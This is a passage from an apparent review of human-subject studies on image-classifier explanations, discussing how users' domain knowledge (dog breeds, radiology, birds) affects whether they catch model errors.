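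Knowing the subject of the pictures may matter more than knowing machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues think people did worse with dog breeds than with everyday objects because they knew less about the breeds. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that their testers relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs, and don't know what testers would do in an unfamiliar field. A radiologist may notice a wrong diagnosis without any explanation, and may also see in a heatmap what a lay person would miss, but none of these experiments tested doctors reading scans. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use. They say an ideal evaluation would have experts use the model in practice, such as ornithologists using a bird classifier.
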